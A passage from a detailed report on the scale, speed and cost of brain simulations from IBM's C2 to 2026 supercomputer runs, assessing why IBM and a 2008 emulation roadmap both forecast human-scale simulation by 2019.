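| Digital Brain, 2024 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | – | – | Identical neurons, no individual synapse records |
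| NEST GPU, 2025 | Leonardo, 1,024 GPUs | 0.23 billion | 2.59 trillion | 11,250 | about 8 Hz | – | Random wiring, no brain areas |
| NEST GPU, estimate only | JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 5,000 | – | – | Nobody has run it |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | – | – | Random synapses that never change |

The growth trend in these runs depends on whether Compass is counted. If it is, the highest counts of both neurons and synapses date from 2012, so a plot of the records rises steeply from C2 to Sequoia and then stays flat for 14 years. If Compass is excluded because it modelled a chip, the neuron record hardly changes between 2009 and 2018, apart from the cerebellum model, and then jumps almost fiftyfold by 2024, with a simulation that did not store its synapses individually.

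The fairest way to extend C2's record is to count only runs that stored a separate strength for each synapse. These runs grew from 9 trillion synapses in 2009 to 11.1 trillion in 2013 and 16.8 trillion in 2018, less than doubling in over eight years. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 30 years, compared with 1.3 years for C2 between 2006 and 2009. This somewhat understates progress, because NEST's random wiring made its task harder than C2's. The two recent whole-brain runs suggest a tenfold increase in synapses every five or six years, but they are only two data points, from different programs on different machines.

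The size of the human brain also affects the trend. DARPA set 100 trillion synapses as its target, Feng and colleagues chose the same number as the brain's total, and the JUPITER estimate also stops there. A group that reaches that number has little reason to add more neurons, and may prefer to use extra computing power to make them more realistic. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer that had only 9 million neurons, roughly the scale of simulations in 2006, but modeled them in much more detail than CerebroSim did.

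## Have simulations also become more detailed and faster?

Simulations have become more detailed and faster since 2006, but mostly in separate projects. The most detailed simulation of a whole cortex has about as many neurons as C2's first network and runs further behind real time. The fastest simulation of cortex with a realistic number of synapses covers only about 80,000 neurons.

### The cost of a detailed neuron

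Izhikevich estimated that simulating one millisecond of a single-compartment neuron takes 5 operations for the simplest integrate-and-fire model and 1,200 for a Hodgkin-Huxley model. A neuron divided into 300 compartments, each with its own Hodgkin-Huxley equations, would need 360,000 operations, 72,000 times as many as the integrate-and-fire neuron. A computer that could just keep up with updating 10 billion of the simple neurons could manage only about 140,000 of the detailed ones.

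This rule of thumb can give an estimate that is too high or too low. Many compartment models put active ion channels in only a few compartments, and the rest need much less arithmetic. But a model may need more arithmetic than estimated if it has many kinds of channel or needs very short time steps, and Izhikevich's count also leaves out synapses.

The firing rate should also have little effect on the speed of a very detailed simulation. In C2, delivering spikes was much of the work, so the slowdown depended heavily on the firing rate. But a neuron with 300 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments needs 360 million operations per simulated second however often it fires. If it has 3,000 synapses and the neurons sending to it fire at 1 Hz, it receives only 3,000 spikes in that second, so delivering them should add little work.

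### From a column of rat cortex to a mouse's whole cortex

Blue Brain, Markram's project in Lausanne, began in 2006 with about 10,000 detailed neurons representing a small column of rat cortex. In 2015 it published a reconstruction of roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The number of neurons had tripled in nine years, while C2 had grown 200-fold in three. Blue Brain's researchers put much of their effort into measuring and classifying cells and working out where the cells' branches would meet.

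Even a network of this size is slow to simulate. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* reports that a detailed model of rat cortex, which builds on Blue Brain's work, takes about six days to simulate 10 minutes of activity on clusters with 120 processors. That is roughly 860 times slower than real time.

Blue Brain later extended its model to most of the area of a young rat's cortex that processes touch, with about 4.2 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues outline how the modellers set its many parameters. The modellers adjusted the density of ion channels in each type of cell to fit voltage recordings from cell bodies and dendrites, the branches that receive input. They based the synapses on experiments that recorded from two connected cells at once. But they had to use some data from mice and some from adult animals to model a young rat, and they applied some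 data from two parts of the area to all of it. The model also lacked the synapses that come from other brain areas, so they injected random input into the cell bodies to compensate. A more detailed model needs more measurements, and modellers have to borrow or guess the values that nobody has measured.

The Allen Institute in Seattle followed a similar approach for mouse visual cortex. Its 2020 model had about 52,000 detailed neurons in a column 0.8 millimetres across. The researchers surrounded the column with 179,000 point neurons, because cells at the edge of an isolated column would have lacked many of their neighbours' signals.

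In November 2025, the institute and several Japanese partners presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to the institute's announcement (Dueweke, 2025), it represented 86 connected regions in a resting state. The cells' properties came from the Allen Cell Types Database and the wiring between regions from the Allen Connectivity Atlas. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that one second of activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate. He added that even much smaller simulations with this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

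The run has nearly the same number of neurons as the one that IBM made with C2 nineteen years earlier.

| | C2, December 2006 | Mouse cortex on Fugaku, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8 million | 9 million |
| Neuron model | Point | Hundreds of compartments |
| Synapses | 50 billion | 26 billion |
| Learning | Yes | No |
| Peak speed of the processors used | 11.5 trillion operations per second | About 400 quadrillion operations per second |
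| Slowdown | 10 (at 1 Hz) | At most 32 |

The processors on Fugaku had about 35,000 times the peak speed of C2's and took about three times as long to simulate each second, so the researchers had roughly 100,000 times as much computing capacity for each neuron. They used nearly all of it to add detail, since the network had only slightly more neurons than C2's and about half as many synapses.

Most of that capacity went unused, as it does in simulations of point neurons. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 quadrillion operations per second for the Fugaku simulation, less than 2% of the processors' peak. At that speed, 32 seconds of computing would be about 26 billion operations per neuron, roughly 70 times what the rule of thumb suggests for 300 compartments. Izhikevich's count leaves out some of the work, which may explain part of the difference. Estimates of the computing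 power needed for a detailed brain model could be wrong by a similar factor if they simply multiply the operations per compartment by the number of compartments.

### How much biology the detail adds

The neurons on Fugaku had realistic branches but lacked some of the mechanisms of real neurons. The group simulated them with its own software, Neulite. *Publication*, a web page about Neulite, attributes part of the software's speed to instructions that apply one operation to several values at once. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the program supports only one type of neuron, with the main ion channels around the cell body and a simplified artificial axon. Ion channels along a real neuron's dendrites can amplify incoming signals, but the model has few or no active channels there, so its branches mostly carry current to the cell body.

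The software also places synapses at random among the positions that the wiring rules allow, which removes some of the benefit of having hundreds of compartments. Inputs close together on the same branch affect each other more than inputs far apart, and this is one reason to model branches. In this model, which inputs are close together is largely random, so the simulation can show how branches affect activity in general but not the effect of any particular arrangement of synapses in a mouse.

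Neulite supports only a constant current as outside input, so an experimenter can't send the model a stream of spikes from a simulated eye or whisker. Arkhipov said the model lacks plasticity, detailed sensory input and the effects of neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole populations of neurons respond. He said that modelling all of these much better would take far more data than scientists have. He also stressed that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong.

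Arkhipov also said that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. A model that fits in memory can still run too slowly to be useful. The macaque brain has more than 600 times as many neurons as the mouse model. If computing time grew in proportion, the simulation would run close to 20,000 times slower than real time on the full machine, and one second of activity would take more than five hours to simulate.

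### Why more processors stop helping

Extra processors divide up the calculations, but, as with C2, they still have to wait for one another's spikes.

How often the processors wait depends on the shortest delay between a neuron's spike and its effect on another neuron. If that delay is 0.1 milliseconds, the processors must exchange spikes 10,000 times per simulated second. To run in real time, they must update their neurons, exchange spikes and deliver them within 100 microseconds. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, write that modellers aspire to run 100 times faster than real time, which would leave 1 microsecond. On LineShine, the supercomputer that ran CerebroSim, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop through the network, so the machine would miss that target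 even if the computing took no time.

The average spike message in CerebroSim is so short that, sent on its own, it would use only about 4.4% of a link's capacity. Combining messages helps, but when a network of fixed size is spread over more processors, each processor has fewer neurons and so fewer spikes to combine.

Feng and colleagues reached this limit with a network half the size of their whole-brain model. The smaller network kept 93% of the ideal speedup from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes, but only 71% at 18,432, because the nodes finished computing before the communication was done. If both percentages use the same starting point, the last doubling made the simulation only about 1.5 times faster. The whole-brain network, which gave each node about twice as much computing to do, still kept 94% at 18,432 nodes.

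Simulations of detailed neurons reach this limit later for the same reason. Each node on Fugaku had only about 60 neurons, which would be a tiny load if they were point neurons, but their hundreds of compartments kept the node busy between exchanges. Golosio and colleagues identify communication between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons, whether the nodes use ordinary processors or GPUs. Faster processors therefore do little to speed up these networks unless communication also gets faster.

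### The race to simulate a square millimetre

Researchers compare the speed of simulators on a standard network, the cortical microcircuit model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann developed from data on rats and cats. It represents the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, with 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses. The neurons fire at 3.2 Hz on average, and the simulator updates them every 0.1 milliseconds. The benchmark fixes the network and requires its activity to have the right statistics, so a group can't set a record by using fewer synapses or neurons that fire less often, as it could with the runs described so far.

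The table gives some of the results that Schöfmann and colleagues collected, together with their own. A slowdown below 1 means the simulation ran faster than real time.

| Year | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 nodes with ordinary processors | 2.46 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, a brain-inspired machine | 20 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, with the work divided differently | 1.00 |
| 2022 | 2 nodes with ordinary processors | 0.53 |
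| 2023 | 1 graphics card | 0.27 |
| 2023 | 35 boards with reconfigurable chips | 0.05 |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore chips | 0.044 |

The best result on ordinary processors in 2018 was 2.5 times slower than real time, and the record in October 2026 is 22.7 times faster than real time, a 56-fold improvement in eight years. At that rate, speed increases tenfold about every 4.6 years. The model is the same throughout, so this is a fairer measure of progress in speed than any comparison between the large runs. But the network has only about a 200,000th of the neurons in a human cortex.

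Schöfmann's group set the record on chips that Graphcore designed for machine learning. These chips avoid a problem that slowed NEST on K, which had to fetch scattered synapses from separate memory. Each Graphcore chip has 1,472 cores, each with 624 kilobytes of memory beside it. A core can fetch any item from its own memory in six clock cycles, so it hardly matters that the synapses are scattered.

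To limit the traffic between cores, the group arranged all 5,888 of them in a grid of 16 rows and 368 columns. Every neuron belongs to one row as a sender and one column as a receiver. The core where a row and a column cross stores the synapses from that row's neurons to that column's neurons. At each time step, the program carries out four operations:

1. Each core updates its own neurons, about 13 of them.
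2. Each row collects its spikes in one list, which has only one or two entries on average.
3. Every core in the row receives the list and looks up its own synapses from those neurons.
4. The 16 cores in each column add up the inputs they have found for the column's neurons.

A list of spikes therefore travels along only one row, and the sums stay within a column. With this method, researchers can also change the neuron model in seconds by recompiling code. On the reconfigurable chips that held the previous record, changing the model often means regenerating the circuit design, which takes much longer.

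Using eight chips instead of four lowered the speed from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time. Updating the neurons was already the smallest part of the work, so dividing it further saved little, while spikes had to travel between more chips. The cores also have to wait for one another. The group estimates that the machine's 35,328 threads, or separate streams of work, each deliver an average of 2.7 spikes to synapses per step, but the busiest delivers about 18. So most threads spend much of each step waiting for a few others.

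At this speed, the four chips process about 22 billion synaptic events per second, slightly more than the entire K computer did with NEST in 2013. K's network had 37,000 times as many synapses, which made it much harder to handle, but the comparison shows how much speed a simulator gains when it stores all the synapses next to the cores.

The same arrangement limits the size of the network, because even the microcircuit needs at least four chips. A human cortex with 70 trillion synapses would need more than 900,000 chips at this density, and the simulation already slowed down on eight. Schöfmann and colleagues acknowledge that the next larger standard models, which have at least ten times as many neurons, would be hard to fit.

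Larger networks run more slowly. Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex, modelling one square millimetre of each, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses in total. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs, one for each area. In 2006, C2's first network had twice as many neurons and synapses and ran 10 times slower than real time at an average firing rate of 1 Hz. For networks of a few million neurons, the main improvement since then is that a few dozen chips can replace thousands of processors, while running a model whose wiring and activity are closer to biology.

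*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* also cites a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex, with millions of neurons rather than the billions in the real one. Simulating 10 seconds takes about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine, which works out to roughly 94 times slower than real time.

### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers might avoid some of these limits because they borrow features from the brain. They have many small processors with local memory, and connections optimised for short messages such as spikes. IBM's TrueNorth was an early example. Makers usually describe these machines by how many neurons they could hold, which can be far more than anyone has simulated on them with realistic connections.

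SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, has about a million simple processor cores, and its builders aimed to simulate a billion neurons in real time. Its real-time run of the microcircuit used 10,368 cores for 77,169 neurons, or about seven per core. At that density, the whole machine would hold 7 to 8 million neurons, less than 1% of the target. The microcircuit is demanding for SpiNNaker because it needs time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and the designers built the machine for steps of 1 millisecond. That mismatch explains why the first attempt ran 20 times slower than real time.

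In 2024, Intel delivered Hala Point, a system with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, to Sandia National Laboratories. Intel gives the system's capacity as 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A network that used its full capacity would average only about 110 synapses per neuron. At 4,400 per neuron, as in the sample of mouse cortex, 128 billion synapses would be enough for 29 million neurons, two to three times the number in a mouse's cortex, depending on the estimate.

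A simulation of the fruit fly's brain better shows what Loihi 2 can do with real wiring. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted the fly's 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses onto 12 chips. Some of the neurons receive input from more than 10,000 others, too many to store separately in a core's small memory. The team therefore rounded the connection strengths and let all of a neuron's inputs of equal strength share one record. No neuron then needed more than 165 records. The method works well only if synapses never change, because learning would soon give different strengths to inputs that share a record.

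The 12 chips in the fly simulation held about 11,500 neurons each, while Intel's figures for Hala Point imply a million per chip. At 11,500 neurons per chip, all of Hala Point would hold about 13 million. Better packing could increase this, since limits on the size of the chips' routing programs left many cores partly empty.

The speed depended on how active the fly's neurons were. In one experiment, the team stimulated about 20 neurons that detect sugar, and only 0.3% of the brain's neurons became active. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, simulating one second took 54 milliseconds, 82 times faster than with Brian 2, a standard simulator running on a conventional computer. When the team made every neuron fire at 10 Hz, simulating one second took 1.7 seconds, less than seven times faster than with Brian 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of hardware may suit the cortex, where activity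 is sparse, better than it suits some highly active regions, such as parts of the brain stem.

### How long a simulated day takes

An emulation would not have to run in real time, because a slow copy could still go through the same states as the original brain. But a slower emulation would take longer to test. The fly experiment lasted one simulated second, long enough to compare which neurons responded to sugar. Tests of learning would need much longer, because the changes that stabilise a memory can continue for hours or days. If an emulation ran 100 times slower than real time, simulating one day would take 100 days.

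| Simulation | Slowdown | Time for one simulated day |
|---|---|---|
| Microcircuit on 4 Graphcore chips, 2026 | 0.044 | About 1 hour |
| Macaque visual cortex on 32 GPUs | 15 | 15 days |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | At most 32 | Up to 32 days |
| C2's faster network of 2009, at 1 Hz | 83 | 83 days |
| NEST on K, 2013 | 2,482 | 6.8 years |

More computers would not shorten this wait. A laboratory could run a hundred one-second tests at once on a hundred machines, but it could not split up a day of learning in the same way, because each moment starts from the state left by the previous one. If the model failed to learn as the animal did, the researchers would also have to change something and simulate the day again, perhaps many times. Ten attempts at simulating one day of activity in a mouse's cortex could occupy nearly all of Fugaku for almost a year.

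The times in the table could also be too short for a brain that learns, because only the C2 and K runs had synapses that could change. Plasticity adds computation at every synapse and makes it harder to reduce memory use. Schöfmann and colleagues stored every synapse separately and consider their system a natural candidate for studying learning over days or weeks. For now, that is possible only for networks of about 80,000 neurons, roughly half as many as in a fruit fly's brain.

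## Why did IBM and the 2008 roadmap both point to 2019, and what happened?

IBM and the 2008 roadmap both pointed to 2019 because they put the computing requirement at about a quintillion (10^18) operations per second, or one exaflop, and used the growth of the fastest supercomputers to estimate when a machine would reach that speed. The first exascale machine entered the standard supercomputer ranking in 2022. Nobody has reported using one to run a human-scale simulation in real time.

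### IBM's calculation

IBM scaled up the faster of its two networks from 2009. The network's 0.9 billion neurons and 9 trillion synapses were both 4.5% of the figures IBM used for the human cortex. It filled Dawn's 144 terabytes of memory and ran at 1/83 of real time on a machine with a peak speed of 0.5 petaflops, or 0.0005 exaflops. On the same terms, a full-sized network would need

memory: 144 terabytes ÷ 0.045 = 3.2 petabytes

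speed: 0.5 petaflops ÷ 0.045 × 83 = 0.92 exaflops

Modha gave the requirements as 4 petabytes and more than 1 exaflop. To estimate when supercomputers would meet them, the team used the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest machines. It plotted the speed since the early 1990s of the fastest machine, the 500th and all 500 combined, then extended the three lines by ten years.

The 2019 date assumed that the team would have the whole of the world's fastest computer to itself. Roadrunner, the fastest in June 2008, ran at 1.026 petaflops. If the top speed kept growing tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had since 1993, it would reach 0.92 exaflops in mid-2019. Dawn was half as fast as Roadrunner and a year newer, so a machine of Dawn's rank would reach that speed in about 2021.

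Modha wrote that such a simulation "may become possible" in 2019, but the team was less cautious elsewhere. The paper's abstract, as quoted by CRN, described real-time human-scale simulations as apparently inevitable, and Gizmodo quoted Modha as saying "This will happen."

In 2011 Fischetti reported that IBM expected to need 880,000 processors. Dividing Dawn's 147,456 processors by 4.5% gives 3.3 million, almost four times as many. Each Blue Gene/P chip held four processors, so 880,000 is probably the number of chips. The estimate also seems to be based only on the size of the network, because 880,000 of Dawn's chips would still have run it about 83 times slower than real time at 1 Hz.

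### What the calculation left out

The 83-fold slowdown was per hertz of firing, so the estimate of 0.92 exaflops applies only to a cortex whose neurons fire once a second on average. At 5 Hz, close to the rate in IBM's mouse-sized run, the requirement rises to 4.6 exaflops. On the same hardware trend, a machine would reach that speed about 2.6 years later, around the start of 2022.

IBM's calculation multiplied Dawn's speed by about 1,840, the product of a factor of 22 for enlarging the network and a factor of 83 for speeding it up. The team had good evidence for the first factor, since C2 had slowed little when the network and the machine grew together. It had much less evidence that a faster machine would speed up the simulation in proportion. C2 had spent much of its time fetching synapses and exchanging spikes, and a higher peak speed does not shorten those tasks by the same factor.

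Two years earlier, the team had made a similar estimate with more caveats. In *FAQs and Summary*, Modha (2007) put the human cortex at 22 billion neurons, 400 times as many as the rat-scale network. Multiplying the capacity of the computer used for the rat-scale run by 400 gave 36.8 petaflops and 3.2 petabytes of memory. A computer that size would have simulated the human cortex at the same speed as the rat-scale run, 9 times slower than real time at an average firing rate of 1 Hz. Based on the TOP500 trend, it would have been available in about 2014. Running the simulation in real time would have required 331 petaflops.

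The estimated speed needed for real-time simulation thus nearly tripled, from 0.33 to 0.92 exaflops. The simulated synapses had become more complicated, and Dawn processed fewer of them per unit of peak speed, while the assumed size of the cortex hardly changed. Modha had already called the extrapolation naive in 2007 and warned that more complex neurons and synapses would need still more resources. He also expected power consumption and floor space to become major obstacles.

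He also included communication, which the 2009 projection omitted. He estimated about 2 petabytes per second, but the inputs he listed (22 billion neurons, 8,000 synapses each, a rate of 1 Hz and 66 bytes per spike) give almost 12 petabytes per second. Packing spikes together could reduce that total considerably.

### The roadmap's calculation

Sandberg and Bostrom had too little data on past simulations to extrapolate a reliable trend. The models and computers differed too much to compare, and large models had only recently become possible. They therefore assumed, conservatively in their view, that simulations would grow only as fast as computing power, without gains from better algorithms.

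For each level of biological detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many parts a human brain has, how many operations it takes to update one part, and how many updates each part needs per second. Multiplying the three gives the computing power needed to run an emulation in real time. They then calculated when a given amount of money would buy that much computing power. They described the result as the earliest possible date for emulation at that level, if hardware kept improving at the same rate. The date was only for the computer and did not imply that anyone would have scanned a brain by then.

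The 2008 roadmap used separate growth trends for ordinary commercial computers, supercomputers and memory. For commercial computers, performance per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years when measured in general instructions, and every 6.4 years when measured in the arithmetic that simulations need. Supercomputer performance grew tenfold every 3.7 years, based on the TOP500 list. Memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years.

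The table gives some of the roadmap's dates. The last column shows the supercomputer dates recalculated for the $1 million budget stated in the original table.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Commodity computers, $1 million | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, recalculated for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged populations of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
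| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Small molecules in each compartment | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

The memory estimates also pointed to 2019. A spiking network with 10^15 synapses at 8 bytes each would need 8 petabytes, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected that much memory to cost $1 million in 2019. Their memory estimate was twice IBM's because they assumed five times as many synapses but less than half as much memory for each.

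The trends are too uncertain to support such exact dates. The roadmap gives 5.6 years as the time commercial computers take to improve tenfold, with a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years. Its formula gives a date of 2042 for a spiking network using the 5.6-year figure, but 2029 or 2062 using the ends of the range.

### A budget of $100 million

The supercomputer column almost certainly assumes $100 million, although its heading says $1 million. Starting from Roadrunner's 1.026 petaflops in 2008, multiplying by ten every 3.7 years, and dropping fractions of a year reproduces every date in the column. Roadrunner cost about $100 million, so at that rate $1 million would have bought only about 10 trillion operations per second in 2008. If the heading were right, the printed dates would all be 7.4 years too early.

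A note under the table confirms that there is an error. The note subtracts 11.1 years for a project that spends $1 billion, which moves the supercomputer date for a spiking network from 2019 to 2008. But $1 billion in 2008 would have bought about ten Roadrunners, or a hundredth of the computing power required. Raising the budget tenfold from $100 million saves only 3.7 years.

The commodity column is based on a budget of $1 million, so the two columns differ in budget as well as in the rate of progress. The difference in budget accounts for more than seven of the 23 years between 2019 and 2042.

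The supercomputer prices had a weaker basis than the speeds. The TOP500 doesn't list prices, so Sandberg and Bostrom took the price of one machine and assumed that performance per dollar would grow as fast as performance. That assumption holds only if the leading machines don't become more expensive. They acknowledged an uncertainty of at least a factor of ten at any date.

### A missing factor of ten

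The computing requirement for a spiking network also contains an arithmetic error. The roadmap lists 10^15 connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second. These multiply to 10^19, but the table gives 10^18. With the larger figure, the dates become 2022 for a $100 million supercomputer and 2049 for a $1 million commercial computer.

The roadmap's method updates every synapse every millisecond, whether or not there is a spike, so neither figure matches the way C2 worked. If neurons fired at 1 Hz, updating each synapse once per spike would take about 10^16 operations per second for 10^15 synapses. Updating the neurons would add another 10^15, for a total roughly a thousand times less than 10^19.

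Real programs use only a small part of a computer's peak speed. On Dawn, C2 used about 4,600 operations of peak capacity per synaptic event. At that rate, a network with the roadmap's 10^15 synapses would need a peak speed of 4.6×10^18 operations per second, which falls between the printed figure and the corrected one. The roadmap counted far too many updates but assumed computers would run at full efficiency, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

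The estimate for electrophysiology may be ten times too high. It assigns each compartment 1,000 operations per millisecond, then multiplies by 10,000 time steps per second, although a second has only 1,000 milliseconds. Read literally, the inputs give 10^21 operations per second instead of 10^22, which would move the supercomputer date from 2033 to 2030. An appendix has a similar mistake in the other direction. It lists 1.2×10^18 operations per second for 10^15 compartments, using Izhikevich's count of 1,200 operations, but that count covers only one millisecond, so the total for a second is 1.2×10^21.

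Sandberg and Bostrom called their figures order-of-magnitude estimates and noted that a tenfold error would shift a date by only about five years. A shift that size matters little for a mid-century forecast, but it makes an exact year such as 2019 much less meaningful.

### Two forecasts from one trend

The matching dates are weak evidence that either forecast was sound, because both extrapolated from the same list of supercomputers. Both started from a leading machine of about one petaflop in 2008 or 2009 and required roughly a thousand times that speed. If growth in those machines' speed slowed, both forecasts would fail.

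The two groups did estimate the computing requirement separately, IBM from a program it had run and the roadmap from a count of the brain's parts. But IBM's estimate was for a cortex with 200 trillion synapses, and the roadmap's was for a whole brain with a quadrillion. Their totals were close because IBM allowed several times more computing per synapse than the roadmap's printed figure did. With the factor of ten restored, the roadmap's total would have been about eleven times IBM's.

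### Markram's ten years

Markram had suggested an even earlier date. In 2005, soon after Blue Brain's computer arrived in Lausanne, he said that better processors and memory "could mean the entire human brain could be simulated within a decade", according to Computerwoche's *Blue brain power*. He expected a one-petaflop Blue Gene to handle nearly a billion simple neurons. At that rate, simulating 100 billion simple neurons, the article's figure for a human brain, would take about 100 petaflops. The TOP500 trend put that speed at late 2015, which was consistent with his estimate of a decade.

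Blue Brain, however, was simulating complex neurons and expected to fit only one to ten on each of its roughly 8,000 processors. Even at ten per processor, simulating a human brain would have required more than a million times the computer's capacity. At the TOP500's growth rate, computers would have reached that capacity in about 2028.

Markram's forecast came true only if he meant very simple neurons. IBM's Compass passed 100 billion of those in 2012, three years early, but Blue Brain's own reconstruction, published in 2015, had about 31,000 detailed ones. By then Markram had already moved the target to 2019. Scientific American quotes him as saying of building a human brain in 2009, four years after his first forecast, "we can do it in 10 years".

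### When the machines arrived

Supercomputer memory reached the projected level almost on schedule. Fugaku, which came into use in 2020, has 32 gigabytes in each of about 159,000 nodes, or about 5 petabytes. LineShine now has about 13 petabytes.

IBM's estimate of 4 petabytes was also reasonable, at least for software that uses little memory per synapse. Feng and colleagues' network of 100 trillion synapses needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes, which together have 2.7 petabytes of memory. If memory grew in proportion, IBM's 200 trillion synapses would need up to 5.3 petabytes. But at the 96 bytes per synapse that NEST used on the K computer, they would need 19 petabytes, more than LineShine has.

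Exascale speed came in June 2022, three years later than projected, when Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine in the TOP500 to exceed one exaflop. The date follows from a count by HPE (2025), which built Frontier and said its machines had led eight TOP500 lists in a row up to November 2025. By June 2026, when LineShine took first place, the list had five exascale machines, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

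The table compares the leading machines with a trend that starts from Roadrunner and grows tenfold every 3.7 years.

| Date | Leading machine | Measured speed | Speed on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 0.001 exaflops | 0.001 exaflops |
| June 2020 | Fugaku | 0.4 exaflops | 1.8 exaflops |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.1 exaflops | 6.2 exaflops |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 exaflops | 75 exaflops |

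From 2008 to 2022, the top speed grew tenfold about every 4.6 years. It then took four years to double, and at that pace a tenfold increase would take about 13 years. The old trend predicted a machine as fast as LineShine for late 2020. In November 2026 the ten leading machines were the same as in June, and only 27 of the 500 were new, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). The list includes only machines whose owners submit a result, so the world's fastest computers may have improved more.

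Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that growth through adding more processors might soon run into limits on energy, cooling and space. They cited a study's forecast that heat would become the main problem for massively parallel computers, though only beyond the next 10 to 20 years. But in estimating their dates, they assumed that the growth would continue unchanged.

IBM's requirement at 5 Hz, 4.6 exaflops, is still about twice the speed of LineShine, the leading machine on the list. The roadmap's date of 2033 for emulation at the electrophysiology level now looks very early, because that level needs 10^22 operations per second, about 4,500 times LineShine's speed. The top machine would reach 10^22 around 2046 at the average growth rate since 2008, or around 2075 at the rate since 2022.

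### What the machines cost

The forecast was further off on price than on speed. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has studied how much computing would match the brain, puts Fugaku's cost at about $1 billion, including technology development, and cites $600 million for each of the largest American systems then planned. Roadrunner provided about 10 million operations per second per dollar, while a $600 million exascale machine provides about 1.7 billion.

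If the first one in 2022 cost that much, performance per dollar grew about 160-fold in 14 years, or tenfold every 6.3 years. This is close to the roadmap's trend for commercial computers and much slower than the tenfold every 3.7 years it assumed for supercomputers. The performance of the leading machines grew faster partly because they became more expensive.

Graphics processors did much better. The same page lists Nvidia's V100 at about 10^14 operations per second for around $10,000, so $100 million would have bought 10,000 of them, for a total of 10^18 operations per second. By this measure, which excludes the cost of the network and the building, the roadmap's date of 2019 was right almost to the year. But the V100 reaches that speed only when doing low-precision arithmetic on large blocks of numbers. AI models need that kind of arithmetic, but delivering spikes hardly uses it.

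### Arithmetic was the wrong speed to extrapolate

The TOP500 ranks machines by a test called Linpack, which solves a large system of equations and keeps the processors busy with arithmetic. LineShine also leads a second ranking, HPCG, whose calculations fetch scattered data from memory. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) reports that LineShine's HPCG speed is only 0.022 exaflops, 1% of its Linpack result. CerebroSim sustained about 1% of peak speed on the same machine. A forecast based on Linpack therefore tracks arithmetic speed that brain simulators barely use.

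Part of the gap comes from the processor cores. LineShine has about 94 times as many as Dawn, and each has a peak speed nearly 60 times as high. But their clock speed is less than twice as high, at 1.55 gigahertz compared with Dawn's 0.85. Most of the gain per core comes from applying one instruction to many numbers at once, which helps little when a program has to look up one synapse after another.

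Sandberg and Bostrom also found in the roadmap that the time to fetch an item from memory fell tenfold only about every 19 years, and noted that memory capacity was growing faster than memory speed. If memory access alone had set C2's speed, eliminating the 83-fold slowdown would have taken 36 years, until about 2045. That estimate is too pessimistic, because more processors can fetch more items at the same time and newer chips keep some memory closer to each core. Still, the gap between 2019 and 2045 shows how much the forecast depended on the choice of trend.

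LineShine's nodes can together send about 4.5 petabytes of data per second. That is more than twice the 2007 estimate of 2 petabytes per second by IBM's Modha, but less than half the total his inputs imply.

### When the simulations arrived

Neuron counts reached human scale well before 2019. IBM's target for a human-scale cortex was 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses. Its group passed the neuron target in 2012 with Compass, but only by using about 260 one-bit synapses per neuron. Its run on Sequoia that year fell short of the synapse target, with 137 trillion. Izhikevich had simulated a quadrillion synapses in 2005, but his simulation had to regenerate them instead of storing them, and it ran millions of times slower than real time.

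As 2019 approached, programs that stored realistic synapses were still far from the target. R&D World's *Researchers Find Algorithm for Large-Scale Brain Simulations* (2018) reported that existing technology could simulate about 1% of the human brain's neurons on a petascale machine, and predicted only small progress on the next generation of computers without new software. At the end of 2024, after the first simulation of 86 billion neurons on graphics processors, Wang and Aimone still described computers as "nearing an ability to simulate the human brain at scale".

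None of these projects has reported a human-scale run in real time. Compass ran 388 to 1,542 times slower than real time. CerebroSim is the fairest test of IBM's calculation because it ran on an exascale machine. By IBM's arithmetic, simulating CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses in real time would take 0.46 exaflops at a firing rate of 1 Hz. The nodes it used have a combined peak of about 2.2 exaflops, so it should have run in real time at a firing rate of almost 5 Hz.

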